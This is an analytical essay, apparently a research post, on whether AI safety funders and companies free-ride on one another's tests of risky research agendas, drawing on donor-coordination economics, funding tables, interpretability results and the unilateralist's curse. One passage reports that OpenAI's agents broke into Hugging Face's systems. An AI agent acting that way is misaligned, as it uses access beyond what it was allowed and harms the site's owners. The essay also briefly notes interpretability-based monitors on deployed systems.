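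The two sides disagreed only about where the next dollar should go, and neither was waiting for evidence about SCI. Even this small disagreement was enough to make secrecy worthwhile. Michelle Hutchinson argued in a comment on the post that donors with similar values could do better by pooling what they knew, funding the original charity in full, and looking together for the next best use of the remaining money than by splitting the cost. Her approach would address the cause of a low *α*, whereas splitting the cost leaves the disagreement in place.

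Good Ventures later adopted a policy of filling only half of a charity's funding gap. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that half is the right share and notes how little anyone had discussed the question. The argument for the policy is that other donors might move their money elsewhere if Good Ventures promised to fill every gap. Hoffman objects in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that this treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything uncooperative, and argues that a fair share for so large a donor would probably be higher.

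### Lead donors who pay to find out

Money and information are harder to separate when a donor can investigate a charity privately. In the bandit models everyone sees the result of a trial, but a donor that has spent weeks examining a charity cannot easily prove to other donors what it found. If it wants them to give, it has a reason to exaggerate.

*The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) shows how the size of a first gift can solve this problem. In the model, a charity is equally likely to be good or worthless, and the first of two donors can pay to learn which. If the charity announces the first gift, the second donor can draw conclusions from it. A donor who hasn't investigated might give as if they knew the charity was good, so a donor who does know must give more than an uninformed donor would be willing to.

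Suppose each donor has $100, the cost of investigating is small, and both kinds of charity always announce the first gift. By Vesterlund's formulas, the first donor to a good charity gives about $43 and the second about $29, for a total of about $71. If both had known from the start that the charity was good, each would have given $33, for a total of $67. The first donor's need to convince the second offsets a little of the free-riding on money, although the two would be best off giving a total of $133. When the charity does not announce the first gift, in some cases the first donor investigates and the second gives nothing, relying on the first to support the charity if it is good.

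Donors may wait for someone else to lead because the leader has to pay for both an investigation and an unusually large gift. *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni 2006) models this as a war of attrition, like the one between oil companies with neighbouring tracts. If investigating costs every donor the same and everyone knows this, the richest donor leads at once, because the sacrifice hurts that donor least. If donors know only their own costs, each waits to see whether someone with lower costs will act, and the project starts late.

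Paying everyone else to investigate may not save the leader money. In Andreoni's example, investigating costs each follower one cent, while proving the charity's quality through a large gift costs the leader $10 per follower. A follower who stays ignorant forces the leader to make the large gift, and can then give almost $10 less. The follower would therefore want at least $10 to investigate.

Andreoni suggests two ways to shorten the delay. A fundraiser can bring together a few wealthy donors to share the cost of investigating, or a foundation or government can lead by awarding grants through an unbiased and selective process. Prestige also helps, because it rewards the largest givers most. A subsidy for the lead gift could backfire, since the gift is convincing only because it is a sacrifice.

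All of this depends on donors giving too little when they know the truth, because otherwise the leader would gain nothing by exaggerating. Funders with an *α* of 1 and the same beliefs could publish their evaluations and trust one another's. A lead funder has to spend more to be believed when the shared goal is weaker.

### Do other donors follow?

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2003), in *After You*, let donors choose the order in which they give. They find that when only some donors know a project's value, total giving is larger if the informed donors give first, because the others copy them. Outside the laboratory, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university campaign. Giving rose when the letter said the campaign already had a larger share of the money it needed.

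That result does not show that donors took the early money as evidence of quality. A project with high fixed costs is useless if it raises too little, so donors may hold back because they expect others to. *Seeds to succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2011) sets out this argument, which Andreoni first made in 1998. A large first gift can then persuade donors to give by assuring them that the project will go ahead, even if they already agree on its value.

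Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested more directly whether it matters who leads. In December 2009, TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms, wrote to 61,466 people who had never given to it, offering to add two dollars to each dollar donated. In half the letters, it named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money. In the rest, it described the donor as anonymous.

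| Within three months of the letter | Anonymous donor | Gates Foundation named |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who gave | 0.84% | 1.06% |
| Average raised per letter | $0.31 | $0.44 |

The difference lasted. From the fourth month to the seventh year, 0.70% of those who had read the foundation's name gave, compared with 0.53% of those who had not. The effect came from people who had previously given to poverty charities that the foundation supported, and so were more likely to know its work. This fits the idea that they took its support as a sign of quality, but these donors may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

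Karlan and List's later tests support that explanation less clearly. In a national survey in 2020, the share of people who rated TechnoServe as very good or excellent rose from 27% to about 35% when they learned that the Gates Foundation was a major donor, but the average rating on a five-point scale hardly changed. The effect also disappeared when respondents also learned that the foundation had investigated TechnoServe before giving. If people valued the foundation's name because they assumed it had investigated the charity, confirming this should not have removed the effect. In another test, on the Charity Navigator website, a list of charities labelled as the foundation's picks raised about twice as much per visitor as the same list without the label, but visitors who saw the label were no more likely to give. Karlan and List prefer the quality explanation but do not rule out that a famous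 name attracts attention or imitation.

The experiments measure how donors respond after a leader has given, not how long they wait for one. The participants were also members of the public, who had little means of judging TechnoServe for themselves. A foundation with its own evaluators has less need of another funder's opinion and more reason to ask how much of the funding gap remains. If a large funder announces a grant to an untested agenda, foundations that doubted the agenda's quality should become more willing to fund it, while those already convinced may decide it no longer needs their money.

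## Do AI safety funders and AI companies wait for others to test risky agendas?

### Who pays for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers charity that Coefficient funds, reports that the foundation gave over $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. In 2017, all donors together gave the field about $9 million.

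| Funder | Given in 2025, in millions | Expected in 2026, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 | $1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 | $350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 | $30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 | $100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 |
| Smaller funders | about $30 | about $60 |
| Total | about $550 | about $1,800 |

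Many of these figures are rough. Coefficient's figure for 2025 covers only the grants it has made public. Longview's for 2026 assumes that it will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion across all its causes, and the share for AI safety is a guess. Coefficient's plans also changed during the year. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its AI giving might not rise much in 2026 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving, 2026). By May Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, posting as lukeprog, expected about $1 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation alone (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog, 2026).

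Some of the money also appears twice, because funders finance one another. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, makes grants to academics with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both among the first backers of Lightcone Commons. There are therefore fewer independent sources of money than organisations handing it out.

The totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies. They also count AI safety funders' spending on policy work and training, not just research. Coefficient spent $157 million of its 2025 total on technical safety research, up from $46 million the year before.

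Much more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic had gone public by late November (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Only part of that money would go to AI safety, but a twentieth of it would exceed everything in the table.

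### One large funder among several small ones

The five funders in the exponential model had equal budgets, which is far from the situation in AI safety. Suppose that the same five budgets belong to one large funder, which has *B* of them, and several small ones. A breakthrough would let the large funder move all *B* budgets to the better agenda, so it would gain *B*(*g* − *s*) a year. Each budget it spends on exploring still costs it *s* − *gp*. Setting cost equal to benefit, as before, gives the belief at which it stops:

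*p* = *μs* / [(*μ* + *B*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*]

This is the cooperative cut-off for a group of *B* funders. Coefficient had 72% of the money in 2025, which gives it a *B* of 3.6. Its expected share for 2026 is about 56%, which gives a *B* of 2.8.

| How the five budgets are divided | Belief at which exploration ends | Budget-years of exploration | Chance of discovering a good agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
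| Equally among five funders | 0.100 | 5.5 | 67% |
| 56% to one funder | 0.048 | 9.4 | 85% |
| 72% to one funder | 0.039 | 10.5 | 88% |
| All to one funder | 0.029 | 12.0 | 91% |

The large funder explores this much without caring about anyone else's results, simply because most of the benefit is its own. A funder with a tenth of the money would give up at a belief of 0.14 even if nobody else were exploring. In this version of the model, then, the field as a whole does not get stuck waiting. The small funders leave the later trials to the large one, which goes ahead. (Whether it is wise to depend on one funder's judgement is a separate question.)

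The calculation assumes that a successful agenda could absorb the large funder's entire budget. If only a few dozen people in the world could do the work, a breakthrough would be worth much less to the large funder than the formula implies, and that funder's advantage over the small ones would shrink.

### What waiting would look like in grant records

If funders were waiting for one another, there should be agendas that several of them consider promising but none of them funds. Finding these agendas requires knowing what funders think of work they have not funded, which they seldom say. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to a call for technical proposals, is an exception. It lists 21 research areas and marks the foundation's favourites and those where it would set a high bar. If other funders published similar lists, researchers could compare the funders' shared favourites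 with the grants they made.

As in the North Sea, what funders do before the first results is better evidence of waiting than what they do after a success. Funders who had been waiting should enter soon after a first funder succeeds, but so would funders who had never heard of the agenda until then or had judged it a poor bet. Before the first results, by contrast, a foundation that had been supporting an area might cut back after seeing Coefficient mark it as a favourite, even though none of Coefficient's grantees had reported yet.

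Finally, delays should be longer where more funders might go first. This would be hard to see because promising agendas attract more funders and also get started sooner. In AI safety, the number of funders may matter less than whether the largest one is interested.

No published study seems to have looked for any of these patterns among AI safety funders. A researcher could use Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants that lists funders and recipients, to work out when each funder entered an area. But *Trace* draws on public sources, so it probably omits private grants and the proposals that funders turned down. A missing grant also looks the same whether a funder was waiting, was unconvinced or never received an application.

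### Other reasons why an agenda might go untested

Funders often blame a lack of good proposals. In an advertisement for recruiters, Coefficient Giving wrote that it and other funders do not receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. Its examples include software to protect AI models from theft, tools for detecting dangerous behaviour by AI systems already in use, and technology for verifying international AI treaties. Peter Favaloro, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, made a similar point about technical research, recalling that when the foundation tried to find out what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

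This does not rule out waiting, because a researcher who sees no money for an agenda has little reason to spend months planning a project on it. How funders respond to the gaps is better evidence. A funder hoping that somebody else would go first would leave them alone, but Coefficient Giving designs organisations to fill them, looks for founders and pays them to start. Its *Project Tailwind* invites people to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns."

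Starting an organisation takes much more staff time than answering an application, and funders have few staff. Hazell (2026), who wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* just after leaving Coefficient, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year.

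In the model, a staff shortage can stop exploration even without free-riding. Suppose that staff time, not money, limits a funder, and that a project on an untested agenda takes twice as much staff time as one on an established agenda until the new agenda is shown to work. With the numbers used earlier, a funder with no neighbours would stop exploring when its belief in the agenda fell to 0.20, instead of 0.10. If the project took three times as much staff time, a funder with a belief of 0.25 would not start.

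Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, questioned whether grantmakers are the bottleneck. He estimated that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, which did not seem to him like many to keep track of. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would enter the field if they had funding. Over 1,500 people applied for the jobs Muehlhauser was advertising, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Coefficient may therefore be short of staff partly because it sets a high bar for hiring and investigates grants in detail. It could lower either standard. In June, Hazell had the impression that funders had begun to investigate less rigorously than a year earlier.

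The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked why they still needed it if money was plentiful. Muehlhauser declined to discuss them individually but gave several general reasons. An organisation may want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient. Its next project may be worthwhile but not as good as Coefficient's other options. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to look again, or the organisation may still be in the queue. None of these reasons involves waiting to learn from another funder's trial. The five organisations are also fairly well established, so their case is weak evidence about untested agendas.

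Funders could still be drawing conclusions from what others have not funded. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers about adverse selection, which here means that proposals still seeking money may be those that better-informed funders rejected. A small foundation that sees Coefficient has not funded an agenda may conclude that Coefficient found a flaw, even if nobody there has read the proposal. Several small foundations could stay away for this reason, each treating the others' absence as further evidence of a flaw. They would appear to an outsider to be waiting for someone to go first, but each would actually be too pessimistic about the agenda to fund it. One reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested an easy remedy, which was for Coefficient to tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had turned down particular applicants.

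Grantmakers may also neglect the same agendas because they hold the same opinions. Hazell, who moved from Coefficient to another funder, Astralis, says grantmakers regularly advise one another, within and across organisations. Coefficient also advises dozens of other funders. Hazell adds that even an organisation with ten years' experience has blind spots, and that a week spent on a neglected area can turn up exciting opportunities. If all funders share a blind spot, an agenda can go untested even though nobody is free-riding.

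Their opinions differ, however. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* sets out one person's plan to limit technical grants to work ambitious enough that it might apply to AI systems far more capable than people. Berger describes Coefficient as spreading its bets across many possible futures. Tallinn gives priority to restricting AI through measures such as liability laws and off-switches, while Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. These differences reduce the number of funders who would be neighbours, in the model's sense, on any given agenda, perhaps to two or three rather than ten.

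AI safety funders differ more in their opinions than in the sources of their money. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Coefficient also holds AI investments and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). If AI shares fell, several funders might drop their riskiest agendas in the same month, and a researcher could mistake this for funders responding to one another. Holding wealth in AI shares can also delay grants while the shares grow in value, if donors cannot easily sell them before a listing. But this delay would affect established and untested agendas alike, so it explains low spending better than it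 explains caution about risky agendas.

Berger also expects Coefficient to be tempted to take fewer risks as it works with more donors, and he wants it to keep making bets that look strange. A foundation that must explain its failures to ten donors may avoid a strange agenda even if none of them is waiting for someone else to test it.

### Funders that went first

The largest recent bet on an unproven approach came from a single funder, Coefficient Giving. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million to Resolution, a new research organisation formerly called Sequent, plus $52 million that depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and rigorous experimental work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. It hopes to make progress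 towards methods that deserve high confidence or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

The full $160 million is slightly more than Coefficient spent on all technical safety research in 2025, and about as much as all the other funders in the table combined gave that year for all purposes. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, so it hardly waited to see whether someone else would pay, and it left itself little time to learn from anyone else's trial.

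The arrangement resembles the unequal version of the model, in which one large funder explores while small ones watch. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and Resolution plans to seek money from others once it has shown some success. If they join then, that will match one of the signs of waiting, but it won't prove that they waited. Resolution does not say whether it asked anyone else, and few other funders could have given that much. The second payment depends on staff and computing needs rather than research results, so it isn't an example of a funder testing an agenda a little at a time and stopping when its belief in the agenda falls too low.

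Coefficient has previously gone first on a smaller scale. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by some Stanford students that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains cohorts of about 100 people several times a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in the field. However, Berger chose this example because it turned out well, and a list of successes cannot show how many agendas the foundation passed over.

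The British government's Alignment Project is a different kind of counter-example. The UK AI Security Institute launched this fund for alignment research in July 2025 with over £15 million. When it announced the first 60 grants, it also announced new partners and another £12 million. That money was committed before any of the 60 projects could have produced a result, whereas funders who were mainly waiting to learn from the first round would have committed it later.

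Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient is speeding up its global health giving partly to create opportunities that future donors can expand. Spending early to benefit later donors is the opposite of free-riding, although these programmes have far better evidence behind them than any alignment agenda.

These cases are evidence that the largest funder does not habitually wait. They provide much less evidence about smaller funders, which are more likely to free-ride in the model and which publish less about what they decided not to fund.

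### What companies keep and what they publish

AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. Unlike foundations, they may lose customers to a rival that copies their discoveries, which gives them a reason to hold back.

The weight *α* on others' gains is then negative. Suppose each of five companies counts a tenth of every rival's gain as its own loss, so that *α* is −0.1, and all results are public. With the earlier numbers, a company exploring alone would stop at a belief of 0.13 instead of 0.10, after 3.9 years rather than 5.5. If it could keep a success secret, its rivals would gain nothing, and it would explore until its belief fell to 0.10, or to an even lower belief if the secret gave it an advantage.

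Some safety results have the opposite effect. A serious accident at one company could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them, so a method of preventing accidents may be worth more to its inventor if rivals use it too. We would therefore expect companies to publish methods that reduce a shared danger and keep secret those that make a product cheaper or more reliable. Many results do both. For example, a technique for finding out why a model gives wrong answers is useful both for safety and for building a better model.

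Companies' behavior roughly fits this. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of its own safety tests on the other's models. Earlier that year the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. Neither case shows how much safety research stays private, because outsiders can't count the papers a company shelves.

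Companies can also fund trials by others. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its product, Tinker, to study the safety of models that anyone can download. Credits cost the company less than cash and bring it new users, so the private benefit may cover the cost.

Foundations pay for some work that companies need. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan. A company that expects foundations to maintain such expertise has less reason to pay for it in advance. This would be free-riding on the foundations' money rather than on information, and it could happen even if no company delayed a trial to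 watch a competitor.

### Did anyone wait in interpretability?

Interpretability is a useful test because several companies have worked on the same technique, the sparse autoencoder, and published both good and bad results. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that translates the activity inside a larger one into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept people could recognise, which would let them see what the larger network was representing.

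The companies did not wait long for one another. Anthropic published encouraging results on a very small model in October 2023 and on one of its commercial models in May 2024. OpenAI followed in June with a study of GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open models that summer. Anthropic's first success may have encouraged the others, but they joined while it was still far from clear that the technique would be useful. One reason may be that results from one company's model do not fully carry over to another's, so each had to run its own trials.

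The first prominent failure came from Google DeepMind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still thought they might be useful for some purposes.

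In the exponential model, everyone's belief would have fallen by the same amount on the day DeepMind published. But that same month, Anthropic released a method for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and it relied on a close relative of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic had reason to read the evidence differently, because DeepMind had tested one practical use and Anthropic was mainly trying to explain how models work. A tool that is poor for that use can still be good for explaining models.

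About twenty months later, on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would turn from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. DeepMind's team had made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier. The order of events is weak evidence that Anthropic followed DeepMind, since each company had also had disappointing results of its own during those years.

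The case also doesn't show much free-riding. Two rivals ran expensive trials of related methods in parallel, and one of them published a failure that could have saved the other money. If anything, they seem to have learned from each other too slowly.

The agenda's success is also hard to judge. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed systems. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A supporter who hoped interpretability would fully explain neural networks could fairly call this a failure, while one who wanted better warning of problems could call it a partial success. In the strategic experimentation model, a breakthrough makes every funder certain about the agenda, but nothing that happened here would have done so.

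Ambiguous results slow everyone's learning. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 15% chance of being good and wants to be 90% sure before expanding it. If each encouraging result is three times as likely from a good agenda as from a bad one, four in a row are enough. If each is only 1.2 times as likely, the funder needs 22 in a row. A funder waiting for another's success might then wait indefinitely, because the success would never be clear enough to act on.

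Alignment theory may be somewhat easier to evaluate. Resolution argues that theoretical research offers more ways to check whether it is right than experimental work aimed at raising test scores. A proof can settle whether a theorem is true, but funders would still have to judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system. Nobody can yet test this for systems much more capable than today's.

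## Would one large funder explore more than several?

A foundation that controls all the money in a field can't wait for other funders to test an agenda first. In the five-funder example, giving all five budgets to one foundation raised the chance of discovering a good agenda from 67% to 91%. But both figures assume that the funders think the agenda is worth trying. If the single foundation's staff wrongly reject it, nobody tests it, whereas one of five foundations might disagree with the other four and test it.

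### How much another opinion is worth

Suppose a foundation recognises a good but unconventional agenda 20% of the time, and foundations judge independently. The chance that all *n* overlook it is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one foundation and 67% for five. The chance of funding a harmful project also rises with the number of foundations. If each foundation mistakes a harmful project for a good one 10% of the time, the chance that at least one funds it is 10% with one foundation, 41% with five and 79% with fifteen.

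Real foundations consult the same experts and one another, so their judgements are not independent. Suppose half the time they all reach the same verdict, and otherwise they judge independently.

| Chance that at least one funder backs | One funder | Two | Five | Fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good agenda, independent judgements | 20% | 36% | 67% | 96% |
| A good agenda, half of judgements shared | 20% | 28% | 44% | 58% |
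| A harmful project, independent judgements | 10% | 19% | 41% | 79% |
| A harmful project, half of judgements shared | 10% | 15% | 25% | 45% |

Shared judgements halve both the benefit of having more funders and the danger. If funders always agreed, five would back exactly what one would.

Each extra funder also adds less benefit relative to the risk of harm. Suppose that good agendas and harmful projects are equally common, and that funding a harmful one does as much harm as funding a good one does good. Adding a sixth funder is then slightly beneficial on balance, but adding a seventh is slightly harmful. If the harm is one and a half times the benefit, three funders are enough.

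These figures leave out free-riding, which the exponential model can include. If the same five budgets are divided equally among *n* funders, those that recognise the agenda start with a belief of 0.25, as before, and the others ignore it until there is a breakthrough. With the earlier numbers, once at least one funder has recognised a good agenda, the chance that somebody explores it long enough to discover that it is good is 10/(10 + *n*).

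| | One funder | Two | Five | Fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery once a funder recognises the agenda | 91% | 83% | 67% | 40% |
| Overall chance, independent judgements | 18% | 30% | 45% | 39% |
| Overall chance, half of judgements shared | 18% | 23% | 29% | 23% |

Five funders discover the agenda much more often than one, even though they free-ride. The single funder would do better only if the five reached the same verdict more than about 85% of the time. If funders judge independently, the chance of discovery is highest with seven of them. Beyond seven, the extra free-riding lowers that chance more than the extra opinions raise it.

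The result depends heavily on how unconventional the agenda is. If each funder recognised it 80% of the time, a single funder would discover it 73% of the time and five would discover it 67% of the time. Two funders would do best, at 80%. A single large funder is therefore a reasonable way to test ideas that most experts already find promising, but a poor way to test ideas that most of them reject.

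### When everyone is persuaded at once

Even researchers who never free-ride can give up on a good idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in computer simulations published in 2007 and 2010. In the 2007 simulations, scientists choose between a method that works 50% of the time and one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the second is slightly better or slightly worse. They always use the method that currently looks better, and they learn from their own results and their contacts' results.

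If everyone sees everyone else's results, the whole group can drop the better method after a run of bad luck, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. When each scientist hears from only a few others, someone is more likely to keep testing that method, so the group is slower to agree but more often right. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. Stubbornness can also preserve disagreement, but stubborn scientists who rarely hear from each other may never agree.

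*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) recounts Zollman's main historical example. A study in 1954 persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they attributed ulcers to stomach acid until Warren and Marshall overturned that view in the 1980s. Other philosophers dispute that the 1954 study was so important.

The scientists in Zollman's model never test a method they believe is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, gave them a fixed probability of doing so. These scientists follow rules of thumb instead of calculating the value of information, but they have the same reason as the funders in the economic models to leave such tests to others. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that scientists left to themselves explore too little, and that encouraging unpopular, risky research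 would sometimes improve the results.

Zollman's finding about communication has not held up as a general rule. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with other numbers. With six scientists, restricting contact raised the group's success rate by only about two percentage points if the better method worked 51% of the time, and not at all if it worked 53% of the time. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, groups in which everyone saw all the results chose correctly in 99.1% of runs, after 20 rounds on average, while groups in which each scientist had contact with only two neighbours always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds.

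Rosenstock and colleagues also found that the effects of communication in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model disappeared when one method was clearly better. They did not challenge the argument about free-riding, and they accept that temporary disagreement helps. But they object to hiding results to preserve disagreement, since collecting more data achieves the same accuracy much faster. Funders can follow this advice by publishing everything they learn while continuing to back different agendas. Wu and O'Connor suggest that when one funder puts all its money into one topic, the others should branch out, and they think a few central funders could coordinate this more easily than many scattered ones.

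### Several opinions inside one foundation

A single foundation can also act on more than one judgement. Suppose it let five programme officers each back an agenda without the others' approval. If they judged independently, at least one would back the good agenda 67% of the time. The foundation would still receive the whole benefit of a breakthrough, so it would explore for as long as a single funder should. Its chance of discovery would be 61%, compared with 45% for five separate foundations. It would also fund the harmful project 41% of the time, unless it kept a veto over such projects.

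Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates how a central funder's selection method affects what a field discovers over 50 years. The first method imitates peer review by choosing the most promising proposals among those similar to earlier work, because reviewers cannot judge the rest. The second is a lottery, and the third splits the grants between the other two. In simulated fields with at least 10,000 possible projects, the lottery and the mixed method produced more valuable results than peer review. The pure lottery lost its advantage when reviewers could judge less familiar proposals.

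Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model. The simulations assume that all scientists are equally skilled and that no project is harmful, and both assumptions favour the lottery. But they show that a field with one funder can still explore widely if the funder sometimes supports work its reviewers would not have chosen.

### The case for a second large funder

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued in 2026 that two foundations of Coefficient Giving's size would be better than one twice as large. Many of Coefficient's grantees could not replace it with another funder, so a programme officer's uncertain decision can determine whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If grantees choose projects to suit one funder, an unconventional agenda may be dropped before anyone applies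 for money to test it.

When one funder dominates a field, its misfortunes can also harm the whole field. Lewars points to the damage done by the collapse of the FTX Foundation, the charity of a failed cryptocurrency exchange, even though it had supplied only a small part of the money for related causes. Lewars also doubts that one organisation can be good at both $100,000 grants and $100 million grants, and does not expect Coefficient to grow fast enough to spend the new money from AI companies, since large foundations can seldom more than double their giving in a year.

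Lewars considers several objections to creating new foundations. They might poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, or hire people with the same opinions. They would probably make worse grants at first, and two might fund the same project. Lewars replies that there are capable people outside the usual circles, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs, and that a lasting variety of funders is worth a temporary fall in quality. Lewars also considers whether a single foundation could hedge by employing people who disagree, but argues that people think more independently in separate organisations than in one office.

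The objection Lewars takes most seriously is that a harmful project is more likely to find a backer when there are more funders. Lewars replies that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders, that they could share information, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

In the example, there is a 79% chance that at least one of fifteen independent funders would back the harmful project, so the reply depends on the funders sharing their assessments. Doing so could also lead them to talk each other out of strange but good ideas. Adding just one funder is easier to defend. In the example, it raises the overall chance of discovering a good agenda from 18% to 30%, and the chance of funding a harmful project from 10% to 19%.

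Lewars runs an advisory firm, Ultra Philanthropy, and manages a small global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money more widely. Lewars declares this conflict of interest and asks readers to discount the argument for it. Lewars argues from experience and general reasoning, and does not compare how fields with one large funder and fields with several have fared.

### The unilateralist's curse

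*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the danger that Lewars concedes. When any member of a group can go ahead alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. For example, the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but his release was enough to start a plague.

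In their model, all *N* members want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the value of a project with some random error. If the true value is *V*, which is negative for a harmful project, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one member wrongly thinks the project worthwhile is

*q* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the project is harmful by one standard deviation, a typical error in judging it. One member would approve it 16% of the time, and at least one of four would do so about half the time. The curse therefore affects even a group with unbiased judgement and no selfish motives.

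Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. Members can share their evidence and reasoning, although this may not settle the disagreement and is risky if the information is dangerous. A member who cannot consult the others can estimate the project's value on the assumption that they all think it is bad. For projects that are good and bad equally often, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each member of a group of two should act only if its estimate is more than about half a standard deviation above zero. In a group of four, the threshold is one standard deviation.

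Alternatively, members can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 drew up safety guidelines.

A vote also blocks good projects. With five independent funders and the recognition rates used above, a majority would approve the harmful project only 1% of the time, but would approve the good agenda only 6% of the time. If two approvals were enough, the harmful project would pass 8% of the time and the good agenda 26%, both better than with a single funder. If all five had to agree, the most pessimistic would decide, and almost nothing unconventional would get through. Such a rule is therefore justified only for projects that could do serious harm. For an agenda that would at worst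 waste money, it stops funders from acting on the disagreement that makes having several of them useful.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have made history worse, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses this as its main argument against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse only offset their caution. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so deference may no longer protect them from the curse.

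### When a funder is right to hold back

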